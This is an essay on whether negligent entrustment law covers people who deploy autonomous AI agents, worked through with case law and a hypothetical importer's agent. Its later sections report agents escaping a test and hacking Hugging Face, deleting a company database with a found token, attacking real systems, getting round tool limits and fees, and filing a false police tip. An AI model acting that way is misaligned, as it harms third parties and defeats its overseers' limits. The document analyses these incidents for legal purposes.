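# When running an autonomous AI agent counts as negligently entrusting a dangerous tool

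## What negligent entrustment is and why it is raised for AI agents

Negligent entrustment is a claim in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, against someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person they knew, or should have known, was unfit to use it. In one of the earliest reported cases, *Winn v. Haliday* (Mississippi, 1915), a father was sued for letting his son drive a car when he allegedly knew the son was prone to joyriding. The claim was based on the father's decision to let a driver he knew to be reckless have the car, so the claimant did not need to show that the father himself drove badly.

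People now give AI agents access to mailboxes, bank accounts and company servers. These agents are AI models connected to tools and accounts, and they pursue a goal over many steps without anyone approving each one. When an agent does damage, the person who set it running can offer much the same defense as the father, that someone or something else was in control. Whether entrustment law defeats that defense depends on how much an AI agent resembles a driver and how much it resembles a car.

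### The elements

Lawyers call the person who hands the thing over the entrustor, the person who receives it the entrustee, and the thing itself the instrumentality. States word the test differently, but a claimant usually has to prove roughly this:

1. The entrustor supplied the instrumentality, or allowed its use while having the power to refuse.
2. The entrustee was unfit to use it safely, for instance through youth, inexperience, drink or a record of recklessness.
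3. The entrustor knew of the unfitness or should have known.
4. The entrustee then used the thing carelessly or wrongfully.
5. That use injured the claimant, and the injury came from the kind of unfitness that made the handover careless.

The borrower's unfitness must also have contributed to the harm. Someone who lends a car to a known drunk has a good defence if the borrower was sober and crashed on ice that would have made any driver crash. Virginia's Supreme Court stated both parts of the test in *Turner v. Lotts* (1992). The owner must have known, or had reasonable cause to know, that the driver was unfit and likely to injure others, and the entrustment must have been a proximate cause of the accident, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

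Courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Under section 308 of the Second Restatement (1965), it is negligent to let "a third person" use a thing, or carry on an activity, that one controls if one knows or should know that this person means to put others at unreasonable risk or will probably do so. Section 390 is narrower and applies to anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable thing) to a person likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". It covers people who sell, rent out or give away the chattel as well as those who lend it.

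The sections also differ on the knowledge they require. Section 308 uses "should know", which can include a duty to find out. Section 390 uses "has reason to know", which covers only what a reasonable person would have inferred from facts the supplier already had. That difference could decide a case against someone who installs an AI agent without reading anything about it. Both sections presuppose that the recipient is a person.

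The Third Restatement treats negligent entrustment as a form of ordinary negligence rather than a separate tort with its own rules. Under section 19, conduct can lack reasonable care because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of the claimant or a third party. The official commentary treats negligent entrustment, or putting a dangerous thing in the wrong hands, as one example. This approach helps a claimant whose facts fit the old pattern badly, as facts about software will, but it also raises the question of what the entrustment label adds.

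### From a servant girl's errand to the gun shop

The usual starting point is the English case *Dixon v Bell* (1816). The defendant had left a loaded gun at his lodgings and sent a servant girl of about thirteen or fourteen to fetch it. He asked the landlord to remove the priming, the small charge that sets off the main one, before giving her the gun. The landlord did so and told her. She pointed the gun at the claimant's young son in play and pulled the trigger, and the boy lost an eye and two teeth. The jury awarded £100. The Court of King's Bench let the verdict stand because a man who had loaded a gun had to make it properly safe before a child carried it, and having the landlord remove the priming had not done that.

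Most later American cases involved cars. Most courts did not consider a car dangerous in itself, as a loaded gun is, so lending one was not enough to make the lender liable. The claimant also had to show that the lender knew the driver was unfit. Firearms cases stayed closer to *Dixon*. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend.

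In 2005, Congress shielded gun makers and sellers from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, but it made an exception for negligent entrustment, which 15 U.S.C. 7903 defines. Under that definition, a seller negligently entrusts a product by supplying it to a person who the seller knows, or reasonably should know, is "likely to, and does, use the product in a manner involving unreasonable risk" of physical injury. Because of the words "and does", a sale to an obviously unsuitable buyer does not meet the definition unless the buyer then uses the product dangerously.

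### Negligence and its neighbours

Negligent entrustment is a kind of negligence, so the claimant must also prove the elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the English version of duty, from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), under which people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that could foreseeably injure those whom their conduct closely affects. Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and in an entrustment case the breach is the handover itself. American courts sometimes test for breach with a rule from Judge Learned Hand. As Herbosch (2025) summarises it in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, a defendant is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. If an agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of sending $50,000 to the wrong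 account, the expected loss is $500, so a check costing $200 that would have prevented the error was worth making. Causation means that the breach brought about the harm, and damage means a loss that the law compensates.

Several other rules can make somebody pay for the same accident. Suppose a van hits a cyclist:

- Entrustment reaches the person who lent the van knowing that the driver was unfit.
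- Vicarious liability reaches the driver's employer, because the driver was at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the driver with care.
- Owner liability reaches the van's owner, because the driver had permission to use it; some states impose this by statute.
- Strict liability reaches a defendant whom nobody has shown to be careless, as with a person who keeps a tiger; ordinary driving does not usually attract it.
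- Product liability reaches the manufacturer, because the brakes were defective.

A claimant may plead several of these at once. Entrustment requires more proof than vicarious or owner liability, because the claimant has to show what the defendant knew or should have known about the driver. But it can apply to a defendant who neither employed the driver nor owned the van.

### What a deployer hands over

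An AI agent works in a loop. A model receives a goal and some information, and produces text. A surrounding program treats parts of that text as commands, such as "send this email" or "run this payment", carries them out through connected tools, and returns the results to the model, which produces the next command. The loop runs until the goal is met, it reaches a limit, or a person stops it. Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) let the tools work on real accounts. A memory, often a set of files, carries notes from one session to the next. A schedule can restart the loop every hour with nobody present. An agent is open-ended when its goal specifies an outcome and the software chooses how to reach it.

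An AI agent involves three parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. The deployer, who may be a bank or a hobbyist, sets the agent running and gives it its access. The user gives instructions to an agent that someone else deployed, like a customer typing to an airline's booking assistant. One company can fill more than one role, and much legal writing also uses "user" to mean the deployer.

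Take an importer who tells an agent to keep the warehouse stocked and the suppliers paid.

| Matter | What the deployer settles | What the agent then selects |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Keep stock from running out" | The steps, and their order |
| Permissions | Access to the mailbox, the bank account and the ordering site | Which of them to use, and when |
| Money | A spending cap, or none | Whom to pay and how much, within the cap |
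| Approval | Whether payments wait for a person | Everything that does not have to wait |
| Time | The schedule, and who can stop the agent | What to do each time it starts, and what to store in memory |

The middle column looks much like the choices a lender makes about which car to lend, for how long and on what conditions. The right-hand column looks like driving. The comparison is a little strained because someone who lends a car has usually had no part in shaping the driver, while the importer partly shapes the agent by writing its instructions and picking its tools.

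Unlike a borrowed car, an AI agent can also delegate its task to other agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on an agent that "distributes work across thousands of specialized subagents", after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. The person who deployed the agent may have made only the first of these handovers, with the software making the rest.

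In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another, owes duties and can be sued. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. It "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so someone else has to bear the duty.

### Why entrustment looks attractive

The question has some urgency because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers agents that go rogue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness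 in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

The hard part of that proof against a deployer is foreseeability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an AI may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that the person who wrote the prompt cannot always foresee them. Under negligent entrustment, the question is instead whether the deployer knew, or should have known, that this agent was unsafe with these permissions. The Mississippi case likewise depended on what the father knew about his son, not on whether he could have predicted the particular collision. A history of deleted files or unauthorised payments would be strong evidence of what the deployer knew or should have known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects negligence claims against users to become more relevant for a similar reason, as the dangers of AI agents become commonly known.

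Entrustment may not add much to ordinary negligence, which also requires foresight only of the general kind of harm, not of the exact accident. It does have one practical advantage with human drivers. American evidence rules normally exclude a person's bad record when a party offers it to show that he behaved badly again, but they admit it where character is itself an element of the claim, as it is in entrustment. That advantage is probably smaller with software, because the rule restricts evidence about a *person's* character.

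Perhaps this is why legal writers have discussed deployers' negligence at length but seldom developed entrustment as a separate theory. Herbosch would hold users liable in negligence when they know an agent's risks well and use it recklessly anyway. This is very close to entrustment in substance, but the essay never mentions the doctrine and turns instead to product liability for developers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, says a court in a negligence case might examine how carefully a company selected its AI vendor, tested the agent before deployment, monitored its outputs and maintained human oversight. In entrustment terms, the first two are checks on the driver. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law to examine when those who design, deploy and supervise agents should be liable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies product liability and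 unjust enrichment (making a company give up profits it gained unfairly) as scholars' two main routes to holding companies that develop AI applications liable, and finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

The idea of extending negligent entrustment to computing is older than AI agents. Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig published an article on negligent entrustment liability for outsourced data in 2007, and Benjamin Walther published one on entrustment and cyberbullying in 2012.

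### What claimants have pleaded so far

Negligent entrustment claims involving AI have reached the courts, but they concern a dangerous person's use of a chatbot. The fullest example is *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026, which lists negligent entrustment as its first cause of action. Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down, but a member of the safety team restored it. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more, according to Doe. Police arrested him in January 2026.

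Her lawyers match these facts closely to the traditional elements of negligent entrustment. They argue that OpenAI controlled access because it could suspend or restore any account, that it knew of the danger from its own flag and her report, and that it kept supplying the product. The alleged duty covers decisions to "provide, restore, or continue access", so Doe treats entrustment as ongoing, and a supplier can commit it by failing to take the product back. If courts accept this, it would matter to anyone who leaves an AI agent running after a first bad incident. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Poritz, 2026) reported an early order keeping the man's account locked, but that order is not a ruling that the entrustment claim is sound.

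A month later, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University filed *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in federal court. Her entrustment count describes the duty in almost the same words as Doe's, but its allegation of knowledge has less support. It relies on what the gunman typed and what ChatGPT answered, with no account shutdown or warning from a victim. In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. There appears to be no ruling yet on either entrustment count.

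The suits over actual AI agents rely on claims other than negligent entrustment. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not itself create a claim. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November California's attorney general sued over the same attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition and seeking civil penalties and changes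 to the company's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

Reports of the two suits mention no entrustment claim, though some of the allegations would fit one. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. An entrustment claimant needs to show that kind of knowledge, but would also have to identify what OpenAI handed over and to whom, even though the agents were the company's own software running in its own test.

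## Deciding who entrusted what to whom

In most car cases nobody disputes the roles, because an owner lent a car to a driver. An AI agent could fill more than one role, and its role determines whose unfitness the claimant has to prove and who had to know about it. Suppose the importer's agent deletes a supplier's order records from an ordering site that the two firms share, and the supplier loses a week of sales. The supplier could describe this as an entrustment in three ways.

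| | The agent as driver | The agent as car | The developer as lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrustor | The importer | The importer | The developer |
| Entrustee | The AI agent | A clerk who gives the agent instructions | The importer |
| Thing handed over | The login to the ordering site | The agent, with its login | The agent |
| Unfitness | The agent has deleted records before | The clerk has had no training | The importer has told the developer he will switch off every check |
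| Main weakness | Software is not a person | The clerk may have done nothing wrong | Developers seldom know much about a deployer |

### The agent as car

Treating the agent as the thing entrusted, like a car lent to a driver, requires the smallest change in the law. The lender and borrower are both people, and section 390 lists inexperience as a form of unfitness. A firm that gives an untrained new clerk an agent that can delete records is acting much like one that gives him the keys to a forklift. Software running on somebody else's computers may not be a chattel, but section 308 covers any "thing", so that objection probably doesn't defeat the claim.

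The clerk must still have used the agent badly. His inexperience helped to cause the loss if he typed "clear out the old orders" without checking which ones the supplier needed. But if he typed "check last month's orders against the invoices" and the agent deleted the records anyway, a trained clerk would have fared no better. Entrustment also requires a second person, so a hobbyist who instructs his own agent has entrusted it to nobody, and a claimant would have to sue him for his own carelessness. If the clerk was doing his job, the importer is usually vicariously liable for the clerk's carelessness anyway, so entrustment matters more when the user is a customer, a contractor or a relative.

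Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, also regards agents as tools. At a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, he promised to resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said AI companies had often announced that their agents broke loose, but that the audit trails (logs of what the software received and did) showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man wielding it should suffer the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), expects that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

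The hammer comparison works well when somebody ordered the harmful act, but less well when an agent received a legitimate goal and chose a harmful way to reach it. WCBM itself attributes the Hugging Face breach to a failure by the people responsible for monitoring and stopping the agents, not to an order to attack. As the consultant Markus Brinsa points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. The FTC also does not decide private injury claims.

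### The developer as lender

The best precedent for suing a supplier is a Vermont case about a loan. Luella Wilson lent her grandnephew $6,300 to buy a car. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*, he drove it off a bridge a few weeks later after drinking and smoking marijuana, and she was held liable for $950,000 to an injured passenger, Mark Vince. Wilson knew that her grandnephew had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs, and she had told the car salesman about the licence and the tests before the sale.

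In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Justice Mahady wrote for the Vermont Supreme Court that the trial judge was right to let the jury decide the claim against Wilson. The court also held that the judge should not have dismissed the claims against the dealer and the salesman, because a jury could find that they too knew the driver was unfit. It sent the case back for further proceedings.

A developer that sells an agent to a customer it knows to be reckless closely resembles that dealer. The *Doe* and *Joshi* suits against OpenAI make this kind of claim, but about a chatbot rather than an agent. Most developers, however, know little about a deployer beyond a name, a payment method and what their usage logs record.

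Ferguson made a similar point about knowledge in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which opposed the FTC's action against Rytr. The company offered more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which generated consumer reviews. According to Brinsa's summary, Ferguson argued that a company whose product has lawful and unlawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*.

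"Reason to know" is also the test in section 390. But Rytr was a consumer-protection case, and entrustment covers more than deliberate lawbreaking. To be liable, the car dealer in the Vermont case needed only to think that the young man was likely to drive dangerously, not that he meant to hurt anyone.

### Which description fits the facts

The agent's log will often show who entrusted what to whom. If it shows that the clerk ordered the agent to delete the records, the agent was the entrusted tool, like a car lent to a driver. If it shows a harmless order followed by a deletion nobody requested, the agent was closer to the driver, and the supplier should look for earlier deletions that the importer knew about. The developer becomes the better defendant if its support desk had a warning about this particular customer and kept the account open.

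Real incidents can be harder to classify. Brinsa reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, so nobody had directed the deletion the way a person swings a hammer, in Ferguson's sense. It is also unclear whether PocketOS had handed over the token. The company had left it where the agent could find it, much as a parent might leave car keys on the kitchen table with a known joyrider in the house. A claimant would have to persuade the court that leaving a credential within the agent's reach amounts to allowing the agent to use it.

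Brinsa separates the developer's settings, the deployer's permissions and the user's request, and notes that harm may come from all of them together. In one of his examples, a user asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint, and the agent sends out private information because the deployer had connected it to outgoing email and the developer had set it to send without confirmation. The user's request was reasonable, so the deployer and the developer are better targets for a claim.

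### Whether software can be an entrustee

The main objection to treating the agent as a driver is the wording of section 308, which refers to "a third person", and section 390, which refers to "another". American law treats companies as persons for many purposes but doesn't treat software as a person, and a bill in Ohio would expressly rule out personhood for AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned of a related gap. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable" as the law stands.

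Desai and Riedl (2026) have a broader worry about describing software in human terms. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. They would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, some of them through engineering, for instance through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. They add that applying the legal idea of an agent to software arguably helps those who want to claim that it has human-level intelligence or even consciousness.

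*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion about legal status. An AI system cannot make an agreement, hold property or forfeit a licence, and the threat of liability cannot deter it. The paper would treat the company providing the service as the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. It also argues that people delegate to AI agents so heavily that human agency is a better comparison than ordinary digital services, which somewhat complicates the view that these systems are mere tools.

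Much of this criticism has less force against entrustment. A legal agent consents to act for somebody and owes that person loyalty, whereas a borrower need not owe the lender anything. The threat of a lawsuit would probably not have restrained the girl in *Dixon v Bell*. Entrustment law puts pressure on the lender, here the deployer, who can respond to it even if software cannot. The warning about language still applies, because calling the AI agent a driver makes it easier for the deployer to blame somebody else.

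One reply to the textual objection is to read "another" by its function. A court would then ask whether the deployer gave dangerous power to a recipient it knew would misuse that power, whatever the recipient was. Mahady quotes a leading treatise for the point that the careless entrusting itself "creates the unreasonable risk", and a reckless clerk and unreliable software put the supplier's records at equal risk.

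But the functional reading would require a court to treat the agent as a person for the accident as well as the handover. Vermont's court had earlier described entrustment liability as arising from "the combined negligence of both" lender and driver, and software cannot be negligent in law. A court would therefore have to judge the deletion as though a human had made it. It would also be treating the agent as a separate actor, which is hard to reconcile with rules like California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy.

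The second half of section 308 covers permitting someone "to engage in an activity" under one's control. This helps with the doubt about whether a login is a "thing", since managing orders is plainly an activity. But the section's wording still requires a "third person" to engage in the activity, just as it requires one to use the thing. The claimant therefore has to name a human, such as the clerk whom the importer allowed to run the agent, and in doing so gives up the argument that the agent was the driver.

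A claim of ordinary negligence doesn't require an entrustee. A carter who hitches up a horse he knows will bolt is himself careless, and nobody has to argue that he entrusted the cart to the horse. The closest modern support is a Tennessee case. In July 2000, Brian Tarver staggered into a convenience store, smelling of beer, and pushed to the front of the queue. The clerk thought he was drunk and refused to sell him beer. He paid three dollars for fuel, and two off-duty employees helped him work the pump. He then drove off on the wrong side of the road without headlights and hit an oncoming car.

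The store argued that it had no special relationship with Tarver and so no duty to control him. In *West v. East Tennessee Pioneer Oil Co.* (2005), Justice Barker, writing for the state's supreme court, replied that the claim concerned the employees' own conduct, not a failure to control a customer. They had helped create the risk by "providing mobility to a drunk driver which he otherwise would not have had". The court applied a balancing test much like Judge Hand's, in which the safer course was simply to refuse the sale. It held that employees must take reasonable care not to sell fuel to someone they know, or ought to know, is drunk and driving, but it did not require them to physically restrain the driver. A jury would have to decide whether the store's employees had been careless and had caused the crash.

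The same reasoning would let the supplier sue the importer for connecting an unreliable agent to a shared ordering site, without having to argue about who counts as the driver. But the supplier could no longer rely on negligent entrustment, where courts already accept that a lender owes a duty to people on the road. It would have to persuade a judge that a deployer owes a comparable duty to other users of a website. That argument is probably more likely to succeed than the argument that software is "another".

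### Who controlled what

An entrustor must have had control of the thing, which usually means only the power to refuse its use. Some courts go further and require that the defendant "is the owner or has the right to control" the thing, which excludes people who have sold it or given it away. Mahady describes an Illinois decision that a father was not liable after selling a car to his son, although the son had no licence and a known drinking problem. A Missouri court likewise found a garage not liable after it returned a repaired car to its obviously drunk owner.

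Mahady sided with courts in California, Georgia and Maryland that hold that control at the moment of handover is enough, and treated the defendant's relationship to the thing as "but one factor" in a negligence case. Tennessee's supreme court took the same side in *West*, reviving a separate entrustment claim that the Court of Appeals had dismissed because the store kept no control over the fuel it sold. It reasoned that an entrustor commits the wrong at the moment of giving up control to an incompetent user. According to Day on Torts' *Western Section Reverses SJ in Negligent Entrustment Case*, a later Tennessee decision allowed a claim against a drunk driver's parents, who had repaid a loan secured on his car, because they "provided and controlled the means" by which he could drive.

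Even the generous version of negligent entrustment requires the defendant to have supplied something. A trial judge rejected an entrustment claim against Best Buy because the car was the plaintiff's own and Best Buy had no control over it, according to a 2016 opinion of the Court of Appeals of Tennessee. Dodson Parker's *Employer Not Responsible For Injuries to Employee Who Was Sent Home* explains that an employer that sent a worker home on suspicion of drug use also avoided liability, because it neither owned his car nor made him drive it.

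How this applies to an AI agent depends a good deal on where the agent runs.

A hosted agent's model runs on the developer's computers, and the deployer connects the agent to accounts. *Agents Aren’t Agents* lists the parties that steer such a system: the trainer sets the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the host writes its standing instructions, another company may wrap it in a product, and the user types a request. If the agent is the driver, it doesn't help a deployer to protest that it never controlled the agent, because a lender has to control the car and not the driver. The importer could have refused the login and can still revoke it. Hosting also strengthens a claim against the developer, because the developer can suspend the account at any time and so has a continuing right of control even by the Illinois standard.

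**A self-hosted agent with an open-weight model.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The deployer then controls the software, the computer and the permissions, so it is hard to blame anyone else. The developer resembles the Illinois father who had sold the car. Under Vermont and Tennessee law, that alone would not excuse the developer, but the claimant would still have to show what the developer knew about this deployer, and the developer may not know the deployer exists.

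Suppose the importer's agent starts fifty more and gives each a copy of the login. Section 390 covers supplying a thing "directly or through a third person", but neither the importer's agent nor the fifty it started are persons. It seems simpler to say that the importer supplied the login to all fifty, at least if he could have switched off delegation or issued narrower credentials.

The case is harder when an agent uses the importer's payment card to rent a server and starts its helpers there. Stopping the original agent may not stop them. In Tennessee, losing control of the helpers would not help the importer, because the wrong was complete when he handed over the card. In a state that requires a continuing right of control, it might help him, and he would then be better off for having lost control of his agents. That seems a good reason to prefer the Vermont and Tennessee rule for software.

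### When a permission is dangerous enough

A thing can be negligently entrusted even if it would be safe in other hands, as fuel is with a sober driver. The fuel in *West* and the loan in *Vince* mattered because of what they allowed a particular driver to do. For an AI agent, that means assessing each permission together with the other permissions and the agent's known faults.

Even a read-only login, which seems the safest because the agent cannot change any records, can be dangerous if the agent also has an email account. The agent could then read a supplier's confidential prices and send them to a competitor. The login is like Tarver's fuel, which was dangerous only because he already had a car.

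A payment card is closer to Wilson's loan, since the agent can exchange money for something else. Wilson knew that her grandnephew wanted the money for a car. If an importer provides a card for freight charges and his agent uses it to rent servers and flood a rival's website with traffic, he is further from the harm than she was. A low spending cap would help him show that he took care, but it does not limit the damage to other people, since three dollars of fuel was enough for a head-on collision. In the more ordinary case, where the agent simply buys the wrong thing, the loss falls first on the deployer, and he cannot bring a claim against himself.

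Giving an agent administrator access is the closest equivalent to handing someone a car, or perhaps a loaded gun. The agent can then delete records, lock out other users and create new accounts. It may also be able to grant itself permissions the deployer never listed, so the deployer has in effect entrusted it with those too.

*West* also suggests how a claimant might prove that a particular permission mattered. Tarver hit the other car 2.8 miles from the store. An engineer who examined his fuel tank concluded that, without the fuel he bought there, the car could have gone only another 1.82 miles. Similarly, an expert could use an agent's access log to find the credential that the harmful step needed and check whether the agent had another way in. If the agent deleted the supplier's records through a security flaw that required no login, it did not need the importer's login to cause the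 harm.

Section 390 makes a supplier liable only for "physical harm", but most of the damage an agent can do with a login or a payment card is to data or finances. Courts disagree on whether lost data is physical damage, and a claimant who has lost only a week's sales would struggle to recover under the section. The old cases are a better guide when an agent can cause physical harm, for example because it has permission to unlock doors, run machinery or change the dose on an infusion pump.

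## Judging whether the agent was fit for the task

Handing over a login or a payment card is negligent only if the recipient was unfit to have it, and fitness depends on what is handed over as well as who receives it. The girl in *Dixon v Bell* could presumably have fetched almost anything other than a loaded gun from the lodgings without hurting anyone. An AI agent may likewise be fit to draft an importer's orders but unfit to delete records from a site the importer shares with a supplier.

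### The usual signs of an unfit person

Courts treat youth as a sign of poor judgement, and when someone gives a young child a loaded gun, they need little other evidence that the child was unfit to have it. But an AI model's age is almost no evidence of its judgement, because a model released last week may be more careful or more reckless than one released last year.

The idea of inexperience carries over better to agents. A model's training may have covered thousands of ordering sites but not the importer's, so the nearest equivalent to an inexperienced driver is an agent that nobody has tested on this task with these permissions. But while a new clerk improves with practice, an agent may improve very little over a year of use, because it usually starts each session with the same model and whatever notes its memory holds.

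Intoxication is temporary, and an agent's reliability can also change during a run because each step builds on the text of earlier ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found an example in September 2026 when it assessed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. Its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems over the internet while repeatedly describing them as a simulation. When researchers showed other instances of the model individual tool outputs without the earlier text, those instances were much more likely to recognise a real system.

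Restarting an agent may therefore restore it, roughly as a night's sleep sobers up a drunk person. But the customers in *Kitchen* and *West* were already drunk when they made their purchases, while an agent normally gets its login before anything has gone wrong. The agent is more like a sober borrower who the lender knows drinks on long journeys.

A driver's history of recklessness is probably the closest match to what makes an agent unfit. Courts usually require more than an isolated lapse. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Mayes* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court held that one rear-end collision and a ticket for driving without insurance did not make an employee an incompetent or reckless driver. An agent that has twice deleted records without being told to has a worse history than that employee, at least for work involving records.

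No public authority licenses AI agents, so a claimant cannot point to a missing licence and the deployer cannot produce a clean one in reply. In cases about drivers, a Texas claimant can satisfy this part of the test by showing that the driver was unlicensed, while many other states treat a missing licence only as evidence of incompetence.

A developer's decision to release a model is a weak substitute for evidence that the agent is fit for a particular task. The decision can involve careful scrutiny. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But those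 tests covered a model that customers never received. When a model passes, the importer learns that its developer found it acceptable for general use, but learns little about how it will handle his supplier's records.

### Copies and updates

A driving record belongs to one person, but millions of copies of the same model may be running. If a copy at another company deleted a database last month, the supplier will want to use that as evidence that the importer's agent was unfit.

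An incident involving one copy of a model is some evidence about other copies, because they share the same weights and so tend to share the same faults. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company, which had a name similar to the fictional target in the exercise. But a copy's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. When researchers reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An incident elsewhere should therefore count for more when the other deployer's instructions, tools and safeguards resembled the importer's.

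A model's name can mislead, so judging whether an agent was fit for its task also requires checking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Similarly, some courts order convicted drunk drivers to fit a device that stops the car from starting if they have been drinking, and the risk of lending a car to such a driver depends on whether the car has that device.

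An update can also abruptly change how an agent behaves. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the later Mythos 5.1. This update was an improvement, but another could make an agent worse. If the developer replaces the model behind the importer's agent, the past year's logs, clean or bad, are evidence about a different model. A deployer who says that an update fixed a problem should still have test results to support that claim.

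### Inability, harmful tendencies and manipulation

An agent may be unfit because it cannot do the work, because it tends to do harmful things while working, or because other people can redirect it. Evidence of one fault is often poor evidence of the others.

The Remote Labor Index measures AI agents' ability by giving them real paid freelance projects and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored only 2.5%. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. An expert's opinion about what agents can do therefore goes out of date within months.

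These scores would help a client who paid for an unusable design. They help the supplier much less, because most failed projects injure nobody and the index does not count deleted records. A score averaged over many kinds of freelance work also does not show how well an agent manages one firm's stock.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct that bear on whether an agent has harmful tendencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, during a researcher's statistics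 project, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

The best-known case does not fit that description well. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. It then submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

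According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic had discovered the submission only on September 28, and the police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

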